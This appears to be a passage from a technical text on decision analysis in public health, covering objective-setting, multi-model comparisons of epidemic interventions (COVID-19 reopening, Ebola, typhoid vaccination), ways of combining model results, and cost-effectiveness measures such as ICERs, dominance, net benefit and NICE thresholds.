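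The importance ratings suggest that many of the ticked objectives were not trivial, even though ticking a box is easier than remembering something. In the internship study, students rated the objectives they had written down an average of 7.4 on a nine-point scale and the ones they had missed 6.8. An irrelevant objective that the researchers added scored 2.9. In the two studies of business schools, 71% and 79% of students had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest.

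Experienced managers had the same difficulty. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on the aims of Seagate Software, a new company within a disc-drive manufacturer. He prompted them with questions and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%.

Bond and colleagues counted means objectives and fundamental objectives together, so some of the missing objectives would not belong in a table of outcomes. They say they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions. Someone who forgets that a business school should have good career support may still choose a school that has it. The risk is probably greater for a committee, because analysts calculate only the outcomes it asks for.

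Combining lists of objectives that people have written separately helps, as it does with options. A follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), reports two other remedies. People listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they saw the names of categories, or when someone warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. A vaccine committee could use patients, parents, nurses, schools and the budget as its categories.

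Language models can also supply a first list. *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, 2025) compared lists from GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with six sets of objectives that decision analysts had published. The model's lists were easy to understand but had a median score of 2.75 out of 7 for completeness. For the evacuation of large buildings, for example, the model omitted the risk to rescuers. It also kept including means objectives after Simon and Siebert told it not to. Keeney thought the evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for evaluating options. In the two cases where Simon and Siebert combined step-by-step prompts with an expert's criticism, the lists became shorter and much less repetitive. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what a committee would get today.

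### Testing the list of outcomes

A committee cannot count every outcome, so it needs a way to decide which ones to leave out. A practical test for each omitted outcome is whether a plausible difference between the options on that outcome would change the choice.

An outcome that is the same under every option does not help rank them, so the analyst can ignore it. For example, if all seven actions in Cumbria need the same emergency control centre, its cost cannot affect their order. The cost would matter if the list also included doing nothing, because that option would not need the centre.

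Export losses could easily change whether killing vaccinated cattle saves money. In model D, killing those within 10 km adds about £122.5 million to the median cost. If this ended the trade ban three months sooner, it would save money overall as long as the ban cost the country more than about £41 million a month. For the 3 km policy, the threshold is about £9 million a month. To use these thresholds, a ministry only has to know whether the monthly loss is likely to be above or below them. If it cannot tell, exports belong in the model.

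The test can also settle arguments about details of the measure. *Impact of a cost functional on the optimal control and the cost-effectiveness* (Saldaña, Camacho-Gutiérrez and Korobeinikov, 2020) modelled the treatment of infected people during an epidemic and compared four formulas for the cost of treatment. The best timing of treatment differed considerably under some of the formulas, but using the plan designed for one formula when another was correct raised the total cost by at most about 0.01%. The model assumed that treatment was cheap compared with the harm from the disease, and the choice of formula could matter more if treatment were expensive.

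The committee has to apply the same check to people outside the target group, since a vaccine for children can change the risk of disease in adults, an issue in the British debate over chickenpox vaccination. It also has to repeat the check when the list of options changes. Genital warts don't affect a choice between two ages for giving Cervarix, but if Gardasil is added to the list, its protection against warts could determine which vaccine to buy.

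## Estimating each option's effect with one model or several

Once the options and outcomes are fixed, analysts need a number for every cell of the table. They usually get them by running a model once for each option, and the results are comparable only if everything except the option stays the same across runs.

### What has to be equal

If the run for one dose of HPV vaccine uses today's population and the run for two doses uses a larger population projected for 2035, two doses will appear to avert more cancers even if the second dose does nothing. Different time horizons distort the result in the same way, because a programme followed for 100 years has more time to avert cancers than one followed for 50.

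Discounting gives less weight to costs and health effects that occur later. At 3% a year, a death averted in 40 years counts as 0.31 of a death averted today. An option that averts 250 deaths 40 years from now therefore counts as averting 77 today, and ranks below an option that averts 100 today. Without discounting, the first option would rank higher. People disagree about the right rate, but analysts have to apply the same one to every option in the table.

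In *Comparison of model predictions of typhoid conjugate vaccine public health impact*, Burrows, Antillón and colleagues (2023) set such conditions for vaccinating children in Kolkata, India, against typhoid, a bacterial infection spread through contaminated food and water. They followed every option for 10 years and discounted costs and health effects at 3%. They also assumed that routine vaccination reached 85% of infants, with or without a catch-up campaign for older children.

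Background assumptions, such as birth rates and the quality of treatment, should also be the same in every run unless the option changes them. If vaccinated girls are less likely to attend screening as adults, the lower attendance is an effect of the programme and should be included in the programme's run but not in the baseline. Assuming equal coverage is fair only if the options would achieve it, and a schedule with a second visit will usually lose some children between visits.

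Simulations that include chance need the same random draws as well. Suppose the number of deaths varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 100, and option A truly causes 10 fewer deaths than option B. With *n* runs per option, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

100 × √(2(1 − ρ)/*n*)

where ρ is the correlation between the results for A and B. If the runs are independent, ρ is zero, and 100 runs per option give a standard error of about 14 deaths. B then has roughly a one in four chance of looking better than A.

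To reduce this noise, analysts can pair the runs, using the same initial infections and the same random draw for whether a particular contact passes the infection on, so that an unlucky start hurts both options. If pairing raises ρ to 0.9, the standard error falls to about 4.5 deaths and the chance of ranking the options wrongly to about 1 in 80. Without pairing, analysts would need 1,000 runs per option to get the same precision. Starting the random number generator from the same seed may not be enough, because once a vaccine prevents an infection, the program can start using the same numbers for different events. Modellers avoid this by tying each draw to a particular person or event.

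### Herd protection

In a static model, unlike a transmission model, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection stays the same no matter how many other people are vaccinated. The two types of model can give very different results even for a very simple epidemic.

Take a basic reproduction number (R₀) of 2 and assume that people mix at random. If a share *z* of the population is infected by the end, the average person has received 2*z* infectious contacts. The chance of receiving none is e^(−2*z*), so without vaccination

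*z* = 1 − e^(−2*z*)

and the solution is 79.7%.

Now suppose a vaccine fully protects 30% of people before the epidemic starts. Only the other 70% can catch the infection, so

*z* = 0.7(1 − e^(−2*z*))

Repeated substitution solves this equation. Substituting a guess of 0.5 into the right-hand side gives 0.442. Substituting 0.442 gives 0.411, the next value is 0.392, and the sequence converges to 0.357, so the epidemic infects 35.7% of the population.

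A static model would keep the risk for unvaccinated people at 79.7% and predict that 0.7 × 79.7% = 55.8% of the population is infected. It would therefore estimate that the vaccine prevents infection in 23.9% of the population, compared with 44.0% in the transmission model. The difference of 20.1 percentage points is herd protection, because the risk for an unvaccinated person falls from 79.7% to 51.0% in the transmission model.

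| Share of people protected | Infected, static model | Infected, transmission model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| 30% | 55.8% | 35.7% |
| 50% | 39.8% | close to 0% |

At 50% protection, each case infects only one other person on average, so a large epidemic cannot develop. Raising protection from 30% to 50% therefore averts more than twice as many infections as the static model predicts.

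This kind of error can change a ranking. Suppose the alternative to vaccinating 30% of people is a drug that cuts deaths among infected people by 40% but does not affect the spread. The drug is better in the static model, where vaccination cuts deaths by 30%, but vaccination is better in the transmission model, where it cuts infections, and therefore deaths, by 55%. A static model is adequate for a disease such as tetanus, which does not pass from person to person.

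Burrows and colleagues fitted one static model and four transmission models to the same typhoid data. The static model multiplies coverage by a vaccine efficacy that declines over time. If efficacy starts at 95% and protection lasts 19 years on average, efficacy after five years is 95% × e^(−5/19) = 73%. At 85% coverage, the vaccine would then prevent 62% of cases in a cohort vaccinated five years earlier. If efficacy starts at 82% and protection lasts six years on average, it would prevent 30%.

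Across the five models, routine vaccination reduced cases in the whole population over ten years by 10% to 46% under the optimistic assumptions and by 2% to 16% under the pessimistic ones. With a catch-up campaign, the ranges were 36% to 90% and 6% to 35%. Herd protection cannot explain all of this variation, because the transmission models also differ from each other. For example, one assumes chronic carriers, who keep shedding the bacteria long after their illness, recover after ten years on average, while the others assume they never recover. Burrows and colleagues found that vaccination had a smaller effect when carriers caused more of the transmission.

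### Seventeen models of one county

One way to deal with such differences is to give many teams the same problem. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, did this in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Sixteen research groups with 17 models estimated what would happen in an imaginary US county of 100,000 people, which had shut its schools and workplaces and had recorded 180 cases and six deaths by 15 May 2020. The options were four rules for reopening non-essential workplaces:

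- Reopen at once.
- Reopen two weeks after the peak in cases.
- Reopen when daily cases fall to 5% of the peak.
- Stay closed until 15 November.

Schools stayed closed under all four rules. For each rule, the groups estimated total infections, deaths, the peak number of people in hospital, the chance of a new outbreak (more than ten reported cases in a day) and the number of days workplaces were closed. They submitted a full probability distribution for each outcome, and the organisers averaged the distributions, weighting each group equally.

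The teams ran their models in two rounds. Between rounds, they saw all the results and discussed them with an independent facilitator. The results were anonymized to keep people from deferring to famous teams.

The discussion exposed misunderstandings that would have spoiled the comparison. For the county that stayed closed, the number of days closed should have been the same in every model. Some groups counted from 15 May and got 184 days, but others counted from the stay-at-home order (228 days) or the declaration of a state of emergency (244 days). In the second round, all the groups reported 184 days.

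It also led the organisers to replace an option. The third rule had originally allowed reopening when cases fell to 1% of the peak, but in several models cases never fell that far. In a small county where the seven-day average peaks at ten cases a day, for example, 1% of the peak is 0.1 a day, so even one case in a week is too many. Workplaces in those models stayed closed throughout, so the rule duplicated the fourth option. The organisers had checked every option in their own model beforehand but missed this.

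The pooled results of the second round were:

| Reopening rule | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 48,100 | 0 |
| Two weeks after the peak | about 26,000 | 96 |
| At 5% of the peak | about 16,000 | 129 |
| Stay closed | 8,527 | 184 |

The two middle figures for infections are derived from the 46% and 66% reductions that Shea and colleagues report. The rules ranked in the same order on all four health outcomes, with staying closed the best, and in the reverse order on days closed. The 5% rule led to nearly twice as many infections as full closure, although the organisers had hoped it would protect health almost as well with fewer days closed. Even full closure left a 71% chance of a new outbreak.

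The median peak in hospital admissions was similar under the two-week rule and full closure, but the full distributions showed different risks of running out of beds. In a county with 200 hospital beds, the chance of running out was 34% under the two-week rule and 11% under full closure.

Shea and colleagues then compared the projections with 84 real counties of similar size that had kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until 15 November. The median number of reported deaths in these counties was 48, and the middle half had between 27 and 71. The pooled projection for full closure had a median of 73 and a middle half from 12 to 228. The projected median was roughly right, but the range was too wide for this to be a demanding test. The comparison also does not test the ranking, because it covers only one of the four options, and deaths in counties that stayed closed cannot be used to tell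 how many people would have died there under reopening.

The process took two months from the first call for models to the final results. The typical group spent 64 hours on it, and one spent 1,000. The organisers limited the list to four options so that groups whose models were slow to run or adapt could still take part.

### When agreement is reassuring

The 17 models gave widely different estimates of the number of infections, but they mostly ranked the rules in the same order, and all of them ranked immediate reopening worst for infections. Shea and colleagues had not expected the rankings to be so similar, because nobody knew at the time how well closures worked.

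The models' agreement on the order is less impressive because the options are one measure at four levels of strictness. In almost any model where closing workplaces reduces contact between people, a longer closure will mean fewer infections by 15 November, whether the reduction in contact is large or small. Using seventeen such models instead of one therefore adds little information about the order. It is much more useful for estimating the sizes of the differences, such as how far the 5% rule falls short of full closure. The typhoid options of Burrows and colleagues have the same structure, since a catch-up campaign adds vaccinated children to the routine programme.

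Models' results can differ more when the measures being compared work in different ways. *Essential information* (Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues, 2017) collected 37 published models of Ebola, a virus that spreads through contact with sick people and with the bodies of the dead. All were compartmental models, which divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered and calculate how people move between them. The study reprogrammed the models to run in the same way, starting with ten infectious people in a population of 10,000, and ran each option 100 times in each model.

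Without any intervention, the models projected between 184 and 9,887 cases. Li and colleagues then changed five things by 30%, one at a time, and ranked the changes by the number of cases that remained. Reducing transmission at funerals came first in 22 models, and reducing transmission in the community came first in ten. Reducing the share of patients who die, which also means fewer infectious funerals, came first in three, and reducing transmission in hospitals came first in two. Admitting more patients to hospital never came first. Li and colleagues concluded that the models' rankings were broadly similar even though their projected case counts differed greatly.

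However, most of the support for funeral measures comes from models that did not represent funerals:

| How the model represents transmission | Number of models | Models that rank funeral measures first |
|---|---|---|
| No separate stage for hospitals or funerals | 17 | 17 |
| Separate stage for hospitals only | 5 | 4 |
| Separate stage for funerals, with or without hospitals | 15 | 1 |

To test funeral measures in the first 22 models, Li and colleagues had to assume how much transmission happened at funerals, so they used averages from the eight models that represented both hospitals and funerals. For the 17 simplest models, the averages put 53% of transmission at funerals, 38% in the community and 9% in hospitals. Reducing funeral transmission by 30% then lowers total transmission by 16%, while the same reduction in the community lowers it by 11%. Because those percentages are the same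 in all 17 models, the models had to produce the same order, apart from chance, and should be counted as one model when comparing rankings.

Six of the eight models that supplied the averages ranked community measures first. Funeral measures can still rank first on average, because one or two models with very high funeral transmission can raise the average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their choices may have made the comparison less fair. They found that rankings differed more between types of model than within them, and estimated that knowing before acting which model was right would reduce the expected number of cases by 11%. Knowing only the right type of model would reduce it by 9%, and knowing only whether the outbreak would be small or large would reduce it by 1%.

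All 37 models also shared the assumption that each measure achieves a 30% change. If funeral measures achieve only 20% and the others still achieve 30%, only four models rank funeral measures first. If community measures achieve 50%, 32 models rank those first. The models can help a health ministry work out how effective a measure would have to be to rank first, but the ministry needs field evidence on whether safe burials or contact tracing would achieve 30%, and at what cost. The ministry could also use safe burials and contact tracing together.

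When several models give the same ranking, it helps to ask what assumption would change the order and whether any of the models could have made it. In the foot-and-mouth study of Cumbria, teams used separately built models to compare vaccination with several kinds of culling, and those models could easily have ranked the options differently. The good results for vaccinating cattle and letting them live are therefore more reassuring than the agreement about reopening rules, although none of the foot-and-mouth models included export losses.

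Den Boon, Jit and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for multi-model comparisons of the impact of infectious disease interventions*, warn that even independent models may share components and data, and that there is no established way to measure this dependence. They want teams to use the same scenarios and outcomes, and the same setting where it helps, but to keep their own basic model structures. If the evidence on how long immunity lasts is uncertain, for instance, it may be better for teams to rely on different studies than to adopt one figure. They also worry that teams who discuss their results will copy each other. Shea and colleagues took that risk in their second round, and the wrong day counts suggest that they were right to. Still, it is safer to discuss what "closed" means than to persuade teams to change how their models represent the spread of the virus.

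### Pooling distributions or counting votes

When several models have estimated the effects of the same options, their results can be combined or kept separate. Shea and colleagues combined them by averaging probabilities. If three models estimate the chance of running out of beds at 2%, 10% and 60%, the pooled chance is 24%. This is the right figure for a hospital manager who finds all three models equally credible, and it includes the 60% estimate without relying on it alone.

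Den Boon and colleagues are much more cautious. They would combine results only when all the models support the same policy, and would never pool uncertainty ranges, because each team includes different sources of uncertainty. They also discourage averaging with equal weights until better methods exist, and suggest reporting the median with the lowest and highest estimates. Shea and colleagues defend equal weights as simple and usually robust. The objection to pooling uncertainty ranges is sound, because a team that ignores most sources of uncertainty contributes a misleadingly narrow distribution. But a manager deciding how many beds to prepare needs some probability, and will have to guess it from 17 separate charts if the analysts don't calculate one. Publishing the individual results next to the pooled ones, as Shea and colleagues did, partly answers the objection.

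Another approach is to rank the options within each model and treat the rankings as votes. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* (Probert, Nicol and colleagues, 2022) argues that this avoids comparing numbers that may not mean the same thing, such as "hospitalised cases" in two models that define them differently. It also limits the influence of extreme models. In the paper's example, four models predict outcomes of 0, 200, 10 and 20, and action 1 is the right choice if the outcome is below 25, action 2 otherwise. Three of the four predictions are below 25, so a majority vote selects action 1, but the average is 57.5, which would select action 2.

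Suppose three models find that option A saves ten more lives than option B, and a fourth finds that B saves 1,000 more than A. A wins the vote three to one, but if each model is equally likely to be right, B saves about 240 more lives on average. Voting limits the influence of the fourth model's extreme estimate, which helps if the estimate comes from a mistake but is a fault if it reflects a real danger.

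The result can also depend on the voting rule. In an invented example, nine models rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them C, B, A; and two rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| First past the post | The option with the most first places wins | A |
| Alternative vote | Without a majority, drop the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes | C |
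| Coombs method | Without a majority, drop the option with the most last places and transfer its votes | B |
| Borda count | Give 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third | B |

B would beat A by five votes to four and C by six to three in head-to-head contests, but it has the fewest first-place votes.

Probert and colleagues applied these four rules to the 37 Ebola models and to four of the foot-and-mouth models. All four rules agreed each time. For foot-and-mouth disease, vaccination within 10 km ranked first when the aim was to cull as few cattle as possible, and ring culling within 3 km ranked first when the aim was a short outbreak. Averaging the projections gave the same answers. For Ebola, funeral measures won the vote, but community measures ranked first when the projections were averaged. The paper's abstract says that voting and averaging agreed in both cases, but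 the paper's Ebola results contradict this.

Funeral measures clearly won the Ebola vote on first places, with 22 of 37, but under the Borda count they led community measures by only 197 points to 191. Of those 22 first places, 21 came from models in which Li and colleagues had filled in the role of funerals from the same averages. Voting cannot correct for this, because it counts each near-copy of a model as a separate vote. Probert and colleagues tested a similar problem by adding models that always ranked the same option first. In the foot-and-mouth example, adding one or two of these was enough to change the winner when options were ranked by duration. Adding models that ranked the options at random did much less harm.

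They suggest leaving out one model at a time to see whether the top-ranked option changes. For the Ebola models, leaving out the 17 simplest together, or giving each type of model one vote, would reveal more.

### Choosing a typhoid schedule

WHO faced most of these problems when it reviewed its advice on typhoid conjugate vaccine. Since 2018, it had recommended a single dose for children in places where typhoid is common, but new evidence suggested that protection might fade after four or five years in children vaccinated before age two. WHO asked four modelling teams whether vaccinating at a different age or adding a booster dose would be better, and a committee of outside experts examined their preliminary results in February 2025.

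The four models described in *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory* (Lambach, Silal and colleagues, 2025) differed in structure but shared assumptions about the stages of illness, the chance of infection, vaccination and the loss of immunity. The committee praised the methods but found the uncertainty ranges too wide for "definitive conclusions about optimal vaccination strategies". It asked the teams to explain why their results differed and to find out which unknowns mattered most.

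In one team's results, the best option depended on how quickly protection faded. If it faded slowly, a health service with little to spend did best with a dose at nine months and a catch-up campaign, and one willing to pay more did best by adding boosters at ages five and ten. If it faded quickly, the boosters were the better choice in most settings. The four models shared their assumptions about fading, so agreement between them could not show whether protection actually fades slowly or quickly. Finding out requires following vaccinated children for longer.

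A ranking can be certain even when the estimated effect of each option has a wide range. If one schedule prevents between 30% and 70% of cases and another between 35% and 75%, the ranges overlap almost completely. But the second schedule still ranks higher if it prevents five percentage points more cases every time the analysts run both with the same values for the unknowns. The committee asked the teams to count how often each schedule reached a set target, which helps somewhat, but the order of two schedules is easier to judge from the difference between them in these paired runs.

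*Evaluating the Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Typhoid Conjugate Vaccine Schedules* reports the later results, from two agent-based and two compartmental models. A dose at nine months, a catch-up campaign and a booster at age five prevented the most cases, about 48% to 64% over ten years where typhoid was common. This was expected because the schedule includes an extra dose. The finding that the best-value schedule depends on local incidence and how quickly protection fades is more useful to a ministry because it was less predictable.

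WHO's main vaccine advisers considered the comparison in March 2026 and recommended a booster at around age five where incidence is very high, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Expert Group*. Children aged five to nine have the largest share of confirmed cases. Gavi, which helps poorer countries pay for vaccines, said at the same meeting that typhoid vaccine competes with malaria and other vaccines for a limited part of those countries' budgets, according to WHO's *SAGE meeting slide decks* (2026). Gavi asked for advice on the best age for countries that could afford only one dose. Those countries need a ranking of the single-dose schedules because they can't afford the winning schedule, which includes a booster.

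## Ranking options on cost and health

Once analysts have an estimate for every option, a committee still has to decide how much money the extra health is worth. In this invented example, the committee can run only one of five vaccination programmes for the same children. The table lists them in order of effect. Costs are net of savings on treatment, and all figures are relative to no vaccination.

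| Option | Programme | Cost | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No vaccination | £0 | 0 |
| A | Older vaccine | £2.0 million | 200 |
| B | Older vaccine plus booster | £4.5 million | 260 |
| E | Newer vaccine, late schedule | £5.5 million | 330 |
| C | Newer vaccine | £5.0 million | 350 |
| D | Newer vaccine plus booster | £8.0 million | 410 |

### Dominance and the efficiency frontier

Option E costs £0.5 million more than C and gains 20 fewer QALYs. It is a dominated option, meaning that another option on the list is at least as good on both cost and QALYs and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about cost and QALYs would never choose E, however much they would pay for health, so the analyst removes it.

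Each remaining option is then given an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is its extra cost divided by its extra health gain, compared with the next less effective option. B costs £2.5 million more than A and gains 60 more QALYs, so its ICER is £41,667 per QALY. C costs £0.5 million more than B and gains 90 more QALYs, so its ICER is £5,556 per QALY. A committee willing to pay £41,667 per QALY for B over A would also pay £5,556 per QALY for C over B, so it would choose C over B.

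Analysts usually explain this with a mix of two options. If 60% of the children get programme A and 40% get programme C, the results are:

- QALYs: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 350 = 260
- Cost: 0.6 × £2.0 million + 0.4 × £5.0 million = £3.2 million

The mix gains as many QALYs as B and costs £1.3 million less. This is extended dominance, and it rules out B even though no single option is both cheaper and at least as effective.

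With B gone, A becomes the comparator for C:

| Option | Comparator | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | £2.0 million | 200 | £10,000 |
| C | A | £3.0 million | 150 | £20,000 |
| D | C | £3.0 million | 60 | £50,000 |

The remaining options form the efficiency frontier. In order of cost, they are no vaccination, A, C and D. ICERs rise along the frontier. If an ICER is lower than the one before it, the list still contains an option that extended dominance rules out, and the analyst has to remove that option and recalculate the ICERs.

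Skipping the recalculation can change the advice. With B still in the table, C appears to cost £5,556 per QALY rather than £20,000, so a committee willing to pay £15,000 per QALY would choose C even though A is better value. *Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a 2026 course lecture, gives a more extreme example, an exercise on drugs that protect people with HIV from other infections. One drug combination appears to cost 3,467 per DALY averted when it is compared with a dominated option. Against the right comparator, it costs 35,722 per DALY averted, and extended dominance rules it out.

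The lecture also advises against reporting negative ICERs, because the same value can describe either a good change or a bad one. Moving from C to E costs £0.5 million more and loses 20 QALYs, while moving from E to C saves £0.5 million and gains 20 QALYs, but both have an ICER of −£25,000 per QALY.

### Net benefit

To choose an option on the frontier, the committee needs a threshold, the most it will pay for one more QALY. It should move along the frontier as long as the next ICER is within the threshold. If the threshold is £25,000, the committee moves from no vaccination to A at £10,000 per QALY and from A to C at £20,000, then stops at C because moving to D would cost £50,000 per QALY.

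Net benefit gives the same answer without any need to remove options first:

net benefit = QALYs gained × threshold − cost

| Option | Value of QALYs at £25,000 each | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | £8.75 million | £5.0 million | £3.75 million |
| A | £5.0 million | £2.0 million | £3.0 million |
| E | £8.25 million | £5.5 million | £2.75 million |
| D | £10.25 million | £8.0 million | £2.25 million |
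| B | £6.5 million | £4.5 million | £2.0 million |
| None | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The two methods have to agree. C has a higher net benefit than A if

£25,000 × 350 − £5.0 million > £25,000 × 200 − £2.0 million

Moving the costs to one side and the QALYs to the other gives

£3.0 million ÷ 150 < £25,000

which is the comparison of C's ICER with the threshold.

Net benefit also shows how far apart the options are. Choosing A instead of C loses £0.75 million of net benefit, and choosing D instead of C loses £1.5 million. Dividing by the threshold converts these losses to 30 and 60 QALYs. It helps to know whether the runner-up is close when estimates are uncertain.

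E ranks above D, although D is on the frontier and E is not. If schools would find the late schedule much easier to run, the committee can decide whether that convenience is worth losing £1.0 million in net benefit, or 40 QALYs. A table that only marks E as "dominated" would leave out the size of this loss.

### Dividing total cost by total effect

A common mistake is to divide each option's total cost by its total effect, which gives an average ratio instead of an incremental one. The average ratios in the example are £10,000 for A, £14,286 for C, £16,667 for E, £17,308 for B and £19,512 for D. All five are below £25,000, so the most effective programme, D, looks acceptable.

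D's average is low because it includes the 350 QALYs that the committee could get from C for £5.0 million. The remaining £3.0 million buys only 60 more. At the threshold, the same money would buy 120 QALYs elsewhere in the health service, so choosing D instead of C loses 60 QALYs overall. Choosing A because it has the lowest average ratio would also be wrong, because the committee would miss 150 further QALYs available at £20,000 each.

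This mistake is common in published work. *Cost-Effectiveness Analyses of Lung Cancer Screening Using Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (Fabbro, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 modelling studies and found that 16 gave only average ratios. Many of these had evaluated a single screening programme, so they could compare it only with no screening. But one study simulated several screening intervals and age ranges, compared each of them with no screening, and reported the resulting ratios as ICERs.

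The best choice is the most effective option on the frontier whose ICER is within the threshold. Fabbro and colleagues call an average ratio within the threshold a necessary condition for an option to be cost-effective, and an ICER within the threshold a sufficient one. An average ratio above the threshold rules an option out, because the option is then worse than doing nothing. But an option can have an ICER within the threshold without being the best choice. For example, A's ICER of £10,000 is within the £25,000 threshold, and C is still better.

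### When options cannot be mixed

The argument about mixing A and C holds only if a country can give different programmes to different children and the results are a simple weighted average. But parents may object if only some districts get the newer vaccine, and running two supply chains may cost more than running one. For an infectious disease, the analyst would also have to simulate the mix, as with vaccinating both girls and boys, instead of averaging the results for A and C.

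However, B is not the best choice at any threshold, even if A and C cannot be mixed. At every threshold, the weighted average of the net benefits of A (60%) and C (40%) is £1.3 million higher than B's net benefit. At £25,000 per QALY, for example, the average is £3.3 million and B's net benefit is £2.0 million. At least one of A and C must have a net benefit as high as their average, so at least one of them is better than B.

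A strict spending limit can make B the best choice. If the committee has £4.5 million and cannot mix programmes, C is too expensive, and B gains 60 more QALYs than A. But choosing A would leave £2.5 million, which would gain 100 QALYs elsewhere at £25,000 per QALY. The committee should therefore choose B only if it has no good use for that money, for example because it comes from a donor who will pay only for this vaccination programme. An analyst who knows about such a limit should keep B in the table.

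### The case for reporting both

The health economist Mike Paulden argued in a 2020 editorial that ICERs are unnecessary because net benefit measures exist. Wonder (2020) reposted the editorial's opening as *Why it's time to abandon the ICER*. The example supports much of his argument, since net benefit takes one subtraction per option and an analyst who uses it cannot pick the wrong comparator.

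An ICER also does not show the size of the gain or loss from a decision. Paying an extra £50,000 for one more QALY and paying an extra £3.0 million for 60 more both give an ICER of £50,000 per QALY. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the first decision wastes £25,000 and the second wastes £1.5 million.

ICERs are especially confusing when an option saves money but provides less health. If C is current practice, going back to A would save £20,000 for each QALY lost. A high ICER is a reason in favour of this change, but it would be a reason against switching to a more effective option.

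The best reason to keep ICERs is that analysts can calculate them without a threshold, and many countries have no official one. From the three ICERs in the frontier table, readers can tell that no vaccination is best at thresholds below £10,000, A between £10,000 and £20,000, C between £20,000 and £50,000, and D above £50,000. With net benefit, the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each threshold and may not include the one a reader needs.

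A net benefit figure can also hide an unreasonable threshold. At a threshold of £60,000 per QALY, D has the highest net benefit (£16.6 million, compared with £16.0 million for C). These two figures don't show that the 60 QALYs D adds over C cost £50,000 each.

ICERs and net benefit use the same costs and QALYs, so analysts can easily report both. NICE asks for a full set of ICERs, excluding dominated options, and for net health benefit where appropriate. Net health benefit is net benefit expressed in QALYs. To calculate it, analysts divide the cost by the threshold and subtract the result from the QALYs gained. NICE wants it reported at thresholds of £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY and considers it particularly useful when there are several options, when differences are small, or when an option provides less health for less money.

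| Option | Net health benefit at £25,000 per QALY | Net health benefit at £35,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| C | 150 | 207 |
| A | 120 | 143 |
| E | 110 | 173 |
| D | 90 | 181 |
| B | 80 | 131 |

C ranks first at both thresholds, but second place changes from A to D. A committee that cannot get enough of the newer vaccine for C would want to know about A, because D uses even more of that vaccine.

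### Where thresholds come from

When a budget is fixed, money spent on one programme cannot be spent on others. Economists call the health that money would have produced elsewhere the opportunity cost. A threshold based on opportunity cost is the amount of spending that produces one QALY elsewhere in the health service.

The 2026 lecture illustrates this with a budget of $100 and several programmes that do not compete with each other. Average ratios are the right measure here because the alternative to each programme is nothing. Starting with the best value, the budget is used up on three programmes at $0.50, $0.60 and $0.67 per QALY (the amounts are only illustrative). The threshold is then $0.67, and a new programme has to cost less than that per QALY to be funded. A budget of $150 also covers 89% of the next programme, at $0.80 per QALY, so the threshold rises to $0.80. A larger budget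 therefore justifies a higher threshold. If the threshold is raised without adding money, new programmes displace existing ones that were better value.

Other thresholds reflect what people are willing to pay for better health, an approach the lecture associates with the United States. The lecture lists $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000 per QALY as common figures in rich countries. For poorer countries, it gives a recommended range of 0.5 to 1 times economic output per person for each DALY averted. The study of pneumococcal vaccines in Paraguay used a much higher limit of three times output per person.

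Governments can also set a threshold for other reasons. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* notes that a threshold set this way may or may not reflect the health that other patients lose. In April 2026, the standard range for new medicines in England rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, the first increase since the government created NICE. The health minister Merron (2026) told Parliament in *Prescription Drugs* that the United Kingdom had agreed to the increase as part of a trade deal on pharmaceuticals with the United States. NICE said the new range was meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy.

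Under NICE's old range, a medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY to get a routine recommendation, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026). Between £20,000 and £30,000, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation. Above £30,000, a medicine did not count as cost-effective. NICE's separate range for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, £100,000 to £300,000, has not changed.

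NICE expects the new range to add three to five recommendations a year to the current 70 or so. In November 2026, the pharmaceutical industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Whether the change improves health overall also depends on what the NHS gives up to pay for the medicines. In *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, the health economists Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) warn that political changes of this kind make cost-effectiveness analysis less informative.

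NICE's new range does not apply to vaccination programmes. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the UK government, still calls a programme cost-effective if its health benefits, valued at £20,000 per QALY, exceed its costs. A minister confirmed this in April when asked about the range (Hodgson, 2026, *Meningitis*). According to the Department of Health and Social Care, an independent group had earlier recommended cutting the figure for vaccines to £15,000.

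These differences would change which option is best in the example. At £15,000 per QALY, A is best, with a net benefit of £1.0 million against £0.25 million for C. At £20,000, A and C tie at £2.0 million, and at both ends of NICE's range C is best. If vaccines and medicines draw on the same budget, applying different thresholds to them reduces the total health gained. Moving from A to C would cost an extra £3.0 million and gain 150 QALYs, while spending the same money on a medicine at £30,000 per QALY would gain only 100.

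JCVI's rule in effect requires a positive net benefit. If the comparator is no vaccination, the rule has the same weakness as ProVac's comparisons of one vaccine with none. At £20,000 per QALY, D would pass with a net benefit of £0.2 million, even though A and C each have net benefits £1.8 million higher.

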